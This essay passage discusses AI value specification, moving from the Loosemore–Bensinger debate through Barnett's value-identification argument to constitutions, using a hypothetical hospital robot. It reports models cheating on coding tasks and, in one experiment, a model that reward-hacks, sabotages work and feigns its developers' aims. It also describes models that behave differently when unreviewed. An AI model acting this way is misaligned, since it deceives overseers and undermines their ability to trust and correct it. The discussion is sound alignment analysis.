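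Experiments on neural networks give some evidence about what happens in practice. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, because they are all approaching a model of the same reality. Researchers can test this by giving pictures to a network trained on pictures and the matching captions to one trained on text, then checking whether the two networks treat the same items as similar.

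Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. Larger networks have more dimensions and more layers to compare, which raises their similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions of 1,024 pictures and measured how high the scores went by chance for 204 pairs of networks. The correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but left it at about 0.85 on a measure that compared only each item's ten nearest neighbours. More capable networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in the distances between them.

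*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. For each network, the researchers joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted how many links two networks shared. More capable networks generally shared more links, but the trend was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match. So the networks seem to converge on which things are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on how closely they are related.

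Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement doesn't determine what the networks' states represent, which is the disjunction problem again. Two networks could have a higher similarity score because both place a mannequin among the sleeping patients. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system uses a state for, as teleological theories of content suggest.

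They are right about reference, but the experiments are still encouraging for an engineer who wants to find HUMAN in a new model. If different networks group things in similar ways, and the language models among them learned from human writing, a modest number of labelled examples may be enough to find the right group. The case for HARMED is weaker, because a network can match pictures to captions very well without grouping a late dose of insulin with a broken leg.

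## Machines that already know what the words mean

Suppose the engineers do find something in the new model that matches HARMED, covering the late insulin as well as the broken leg. The robot now has a good concept of harm. Many critics of the Friendly AI argument think this solves the problem, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what "harm" means and so would be unlikely to run Ben over on a technicality.

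### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014) gave a detailed version of this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to Gary Marcus's example of a computer that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, a machine maximises happiness by rewiring people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore pointed out that we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet the machine in the story is supposed to be superintelligent.

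His target was a machine built like a far more capable version of the hospital planner, with symbols that each stand for something, rules for combining them and a list of written goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine concludes that the drip achieves its goal, and its programmers protest that they meant nothing of the sort.
2. To go ahead anyway, it must treat its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
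3. But an intelligent machine knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract symbols have no clear extension, its probabilities contain errors, and it had to cut its searches short.
4. It therefore contradicts itself, and a system that incoherent could never become powerful enough to be unstoppable.

Loosemore predicted that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to use what he called swarm relaxation. In this design, many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so no single goal statement could make the whole system fail. He argued that about seven billion people already worked this way, and that no logic-based machine had general intelligence.

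The trouble is in the second step, because a machine can doubt every conclusion it reaches and still go ahead. The planner can be wrong about the quickest route, because that is a conclusion the facts may contradict, but it didn't infer its goal formula from anything. A participant in the online debate suggested that Loosemore was describing infallibility about goals, not about logic. A robot whose goal is to keep a certain string off its list can doubt its map, its camera and its arithmetic, and use these doubts to get better at that goal. When the programmers protest, it learns what they meant, but that isn't part of its test for success.

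Loosemore's argument has real force against a machine whose goal is a word it must interpret, but very little against one whose goal is a fixed test. Suppose the goal contains the word "happiness", and the machine has to use everything it knows to work out what the word covers. Nearly all of that knowledge counts against the dopamine drip. A machine that still chose the drip would be bad at interpreting words, and probably bad at much else.

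He also proposed *checking code*, which would compare the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that before consulting them. The answer depends on how the check is written. If satisfaction is a quantity to maximise, rewiring is a way to raise it. If the programmers must approve every action first, they must also approve rewiring, and Loosemore is right. The second version resembles Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions, and like them it requires somebody to define its terms, in this case what counts as approval and who counts as a programmer.

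### The genie that knows

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in his essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Bensinger granted that a superintelligent machine would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than the makers themselves. But this understanding would belong to the part of the program that models the world. The goal code determines which outcomes the program brings about, and improving the world model doesn't change that code.

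Here are the two parts in a hospital robot with an excellent world model and the original goal.

The learned world model represents that Ben is a visitor lying in the corridor, that the cart would break his leg, and that any nurse would call that harm.

GOAL TEST (typed in by the programmer)
   For every name that follows HUMAN on the list,
   fail the plan if the same name follows HARMED.
```

Everything in the upper half is true, and the robot can use it, for example to predict that a nurse will come running and block the corridor. But the lower half never consults the upper half. The clerk hasn't entered HUMAN(BEN), so the plan passes. For the robot's knowledge to protect Ben, the program needs another line:

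```
   HARMED(x) counts as true if and only if the world model
   answers yes to "Would this plan harm x?"
```

A similar line would have to deal with HUMAN. When someone writes these lines, the world model must already be able to answer such questions. Bensinger thought the critics had gone wrong on this point. Programmers write the goal of an early, weak version of the machine, which he called the seed, and the seed doesn't yet understand "harm". By the time a later version does, it is already pursuing whatever goal the programmers managed to write, and it has no reason to replace that goal with the one they meant.

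Bensinger argued that programmers can't avoid this problem by telling the seed to adopt Friendly goals once it is clever enough to understand them, because they must code that instruction before the machine can interpret it. They would have to supply signs by which the machine could later recognise Friendliness, and those signs could be wrong. He also doubted that understanding meaning was a single problem, since different kinds of meaning might need different methods. Working out what people mean by their instructions might require most of a theory of human values anyway.

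A 2017 MIRI research agenda uses contraception to illustrate the gap between knowing what was intended and pursuing it. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but this hasn't made them disapprove of contraceptives. Similarly, a confidence trickster may understand a victim's interests better than the victim's family does, and use that understanding to rob the victim.

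The logical point is correct, and Loosemore's paper doesn't refute it. But Bensinger's conclusion also relies on a forecast that machines would understand ordinary language only after people had set their goals and it was nearly too late to change them.

### Barnett's challenge

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes Bensinger admitting that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". GPT-4 could understand a great many English sentences without having much control over anything.

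Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He noted that they had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. His argument concerns *value identification*, MIRI's term for a step between knowing human values and pursuing them.

| | What it means for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Somewhere in its world model, the robot represents the fact that trapping the emergency cord could harm the patient. |
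| Identification | A programmer can describe any plan and get back a usable answer about whether it would harm anyone. |
| Pursuit | The robot rejects plans because they would harm someone. |

Understanding doesn't guarantee identification, because a machine might lie about what it knows or not answer. Barnett held that GPT-4 was already nearly as good as an average person at identification, at least in text. Someone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a sensible answer. He also pointed out that it generally did what people intended rather than just what they literally said. He did not claim that it cared about human welfare.

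Barnett then quoted MIRI's researchers to show that they had expected identification to be hard. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A year later Soares compared a badly specified goal to Mickey Mouse's order to a magic broom in *Fantasia*, which fills the cauldron as instructed and then floods the room. An older essay by Yudkowsky describes a wish-granting device that, when asked to get someone's mother away from a burning building, flings her out of it. Barnett reads these stories as examples of instructions that leave out most of what the speaker wants, which he thinks language models handle fairly well.

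Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily, and that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. The hard part, in his view, was getting anything in particular into its preferences, and the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful parts but would not remove the main obstacle.

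Others argued about whether the missing line of code had become easy to write, since a program could now ask GPT-4 what is good. One sceptic answered that it is just as easy to write a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever picks up, which nobody regards as progress. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the corridor, whereas a language model can be part of the robot and examine every plan in full.

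Suppose the model judges 99 per cent of dangerous plans correctly, and the robot can think of 1,000 dangerous short cuts. About ten of them will pass. A robot that takes the fastest plan that passes may well choose one of the ten, because short cuts tend to be faster than safe plans. Barnett thought it unreasonable to ask for better than human judgement. That would be true if the model were checking a nurse's plans, but a planner that tries thousands of routes gives the model far more chances to make a mistake.

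Bensinger's side gave another reason to expect machines to learn facts more readily than goals. A robot with false beliefs about lifts gets stuck, and whatever makes it more capable will tend to correct them, but it can work perfectly well with the wrong goal. A critic answered that trainers can penalise bad choices as firmly as the world penalises false beliefs, but this is true only of the choices they see. If a supervisor reviews every training run, a robot that avoids harming people and one that avoids doing anything the supervisor would mark down both get full marks, so no amount of such training favours the first. The two robots will behave differently once their actions go unreviewed.

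Barnett has the better case on the history. "Magical Categories" was largely about where a learner would draw the boundary of a word, and current models mostly draw it where people do. A year later, Barnett made the point more simply, writing that people in these discussions around 2015 commonly imagined a machine that rigidly followed an assigned goal to a disastrous extreme, and that language models don't typically treat instructions that way. But Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, even though he chose his examples poorly. A model that gives good answers about harm has shown that it can tell what is harmful, but not how it will choose when it acts.

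### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the two sides were arguing mainly about that separate question. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a model's friendly answers reveal little about its motives, because its developers trained it until it gave such answers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that one could say this about anybody's behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, they argued, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

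The cookie example leaves out the training. People trust the colleague partly because they know what other people are like, and because the colleague hasn't been through thousands of trials that rewarded appearing generous. Barnett and his co-authors have a better argument. They think training is more like an upbringing than like evolution, to which Yudkowsky and Soares compared it. Evolution gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted, but it can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly. A person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect training to shape a model's values closely, though people raised with a rule don't always follow it.

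The evidence is also disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in cases of bad behaviour, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and his colleagues reply that cheating is thoroughly human. For a written goal, it hardly matters which description is right, because the model presumably knew enough to tell that its user wanted a working program. If so, the problem was that it failed to act on what it knew, which is where Bensinger had said to look.

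*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that people can now convey what they mean to a computer, which nobody could do ten years ago, so arguments from before about 2022 should be reconsidered. But it also stresses that the problem, though tractable, is not solved. People can still trick models into acting against their values, and those values sometimes fail without any trick. Models also forget most things from one conversation to the next, so their developers have so far faced the easiest version of the problem, which is keeping values steady for a short time.

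How much failure anyone can tolerate depends on what the machine is for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the aim should be a system that follows instructions safely, not one that pursues a perfect set of values on its own initiative. In such a system, the motives that matter most are the ones that make it refuse to go rogue. A hospital could accept a robot that was unsure whether a late delivery counted as harm, as long as it reliably stopped when a nurse told it to. But the hospital couldn't safely give the same robot control of the building and an order to minimise harm.

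### Whether a model's words refer

Unlike the planner, a language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked whether such vectors could refer to anything outside the text. They set aside whether models understand language.

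"The Vector Grounding Problem" proposes two conditions for grounding an internal state, combining the causal and teleological theories that Harnad's critics had debated. The state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly, since the people who wrote it lived in the world and described it. Most people have learned about quarks in a similarly indirect way.

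For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If developers reward a model for accurate answers, they favour internal states that carry correct information about the world. On their account, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. Connecting a language model to a robot does not help its words refer unless training has also tied the model's internal states to success in the world, as developers of some recent robot models try to do.

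The proposal works better for HUMAN than for HARMED. The accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium, but the success of fine-tuning a model to be harmless depends on what raters or another model label harmful. The states that survive fine-tuning might carry information about harm, or about what raters dislike. The same problem arises with the detector that a manufacturer selected by counting accident reports. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that a model's concepts don't correspond to human ones at all.

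Not everyone accepts the solution. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Harnad still holds that a system can't get the meaning of all its words from other people's descriptions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the more modest claim that if models have any grounding, it comes from traces left in language by people using words to refer to things.

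A 2025 experiment shows how such a connection might arise. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Shuyu Wu, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues gave a model two separate symbols for each thing, one that recorded its presence in a scene and one for the spoken word. Nothing in the program linked the two, but during training the model came to expect the word "book" more strongly when the scene contained a book. The researchers traced this to parts of the model's middle layers that gather information from the scene. In the basic version, though, the scene was a string of symbols that people had supplied, so the model was linking symbols to other symbols, much as in Rapaport's defence of syntax.

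Luciano Floridi, who helped formulate the zero commitment condition, and two colleagues argued in 2025 that language models bypass the grounding problem rather than solve it. The models work on text that people have already given meaning, and they borrow that meaning. This is acceptable for a goal system, since a model that borrows the ordinary meaning of "harm" has the meaning the programmer wanted.

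### Goals in plain English

Developers now use this borrowed meaning to set goals. *Alignment is proven tractable* describes how, in 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, using people's feedback on how well it followed instructions. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, although the original was more than a hundred times larger. So the larger model's extra knowledge of language had not made it better at doing what people asked. Bensinger would have expected that, and fixing it took fairly few resources.

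Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which starts from a list of principles in ordinary English. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then uses the same principles to choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and its choices serve as the reward for further training.

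McDermott's renaming test gives a different result for a language model. The hospital planner ran exactly as before when G109 replaced HARMED, because it never used the word's meaning. If Anthropic replaced "harm" with G109 throughout its principles, they would no longer specify what the model should criticise, and the training would fail. The English word matters because it picks out a concept that the model has already learned. During training, it supplies the missing connection between the world model and the goal test.

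The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies heavily on the model already knowing what words mean. It is long and mostly explains its reasons, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. It uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense instead of defining them, so the goal depends on something outside the document, roughly as Yudkowsky's external reference semantics had proposed. For harm, it lists factors to weigh, including how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and whether the people affected have consented. No injury detector would have caught the harm in giving a patient a blood transfusion they had refused, but a reader of this list can at least see that the patient didn't consent.

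Robots raise the further question of whether a model can apply such principles to what it sees. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with the ASIMOV benchmark. They built dangerous situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and measured how often a model agreed with people about what a robot should do. They also had a model write robot constitutions from this material and amend rules that proved too crude. With the best generated constitution, agreement reached 84.3 per cent, higher than with constitutions written by people or with none.

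That leaves disagreement on about one question in six. The researchers chose difficult situations, and more recent models may do better, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often a robot would hurt somebody. A hand-coded list of harms couldn't have produced any answer to most of these questions. But this score measures what Barnett calls identification, and a robot can correctly identify a plan as harmful and still carry it out.

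Writing goals in prose removes the part of the hand-coding problem that Cyc's axiom writers and Weld and Etzioni's users could not solve. Nobody has to list the ways people can be harmed or give necessary and sufficient conditions for being human. The hospital can write "don't harm anyone", and a current model will apply this to visitors, emergency cords and late insulin without a separate entry for each.

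Developers now attach the words to behaviour through training, where the connection is harder to inspect. A programmer who changes HUMAN to PATIENT in the planner's file knows exactly what the planner will now test. Someone who changes a sentence in a constitution has to retrain the model, or put the new sentence in its instructions, and then test what difference it made. Anyone can still read the text, but the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from that text in training. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues on philosophical grounds that no set of principles, learned preferences or reward function can by itself keep a machine's behaviour acceptable as it becomes more capable and independent. This may be too strong, since a model that interprets principles well could apply them to cases their writers never imagined, as judges do. But acceptable behaviour would then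 depend on that ability, which developers would also have to train.

Training can also teach a model things that nobody wrote down. *Alignment is proven tractable* reports an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to exploit loopholes in its coding exercises, then began to sabotage other work and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable in these exercises, it still exploited them but didn't develop the wider bad behaviour. Being told this changed what the cheating meant, so the model learned something different from it. A hospital that rewards its robot for punctual deliveries therefore has to consider what the robot learns each time it gets away with a short cut, whatever the robot's constitution says about harm.
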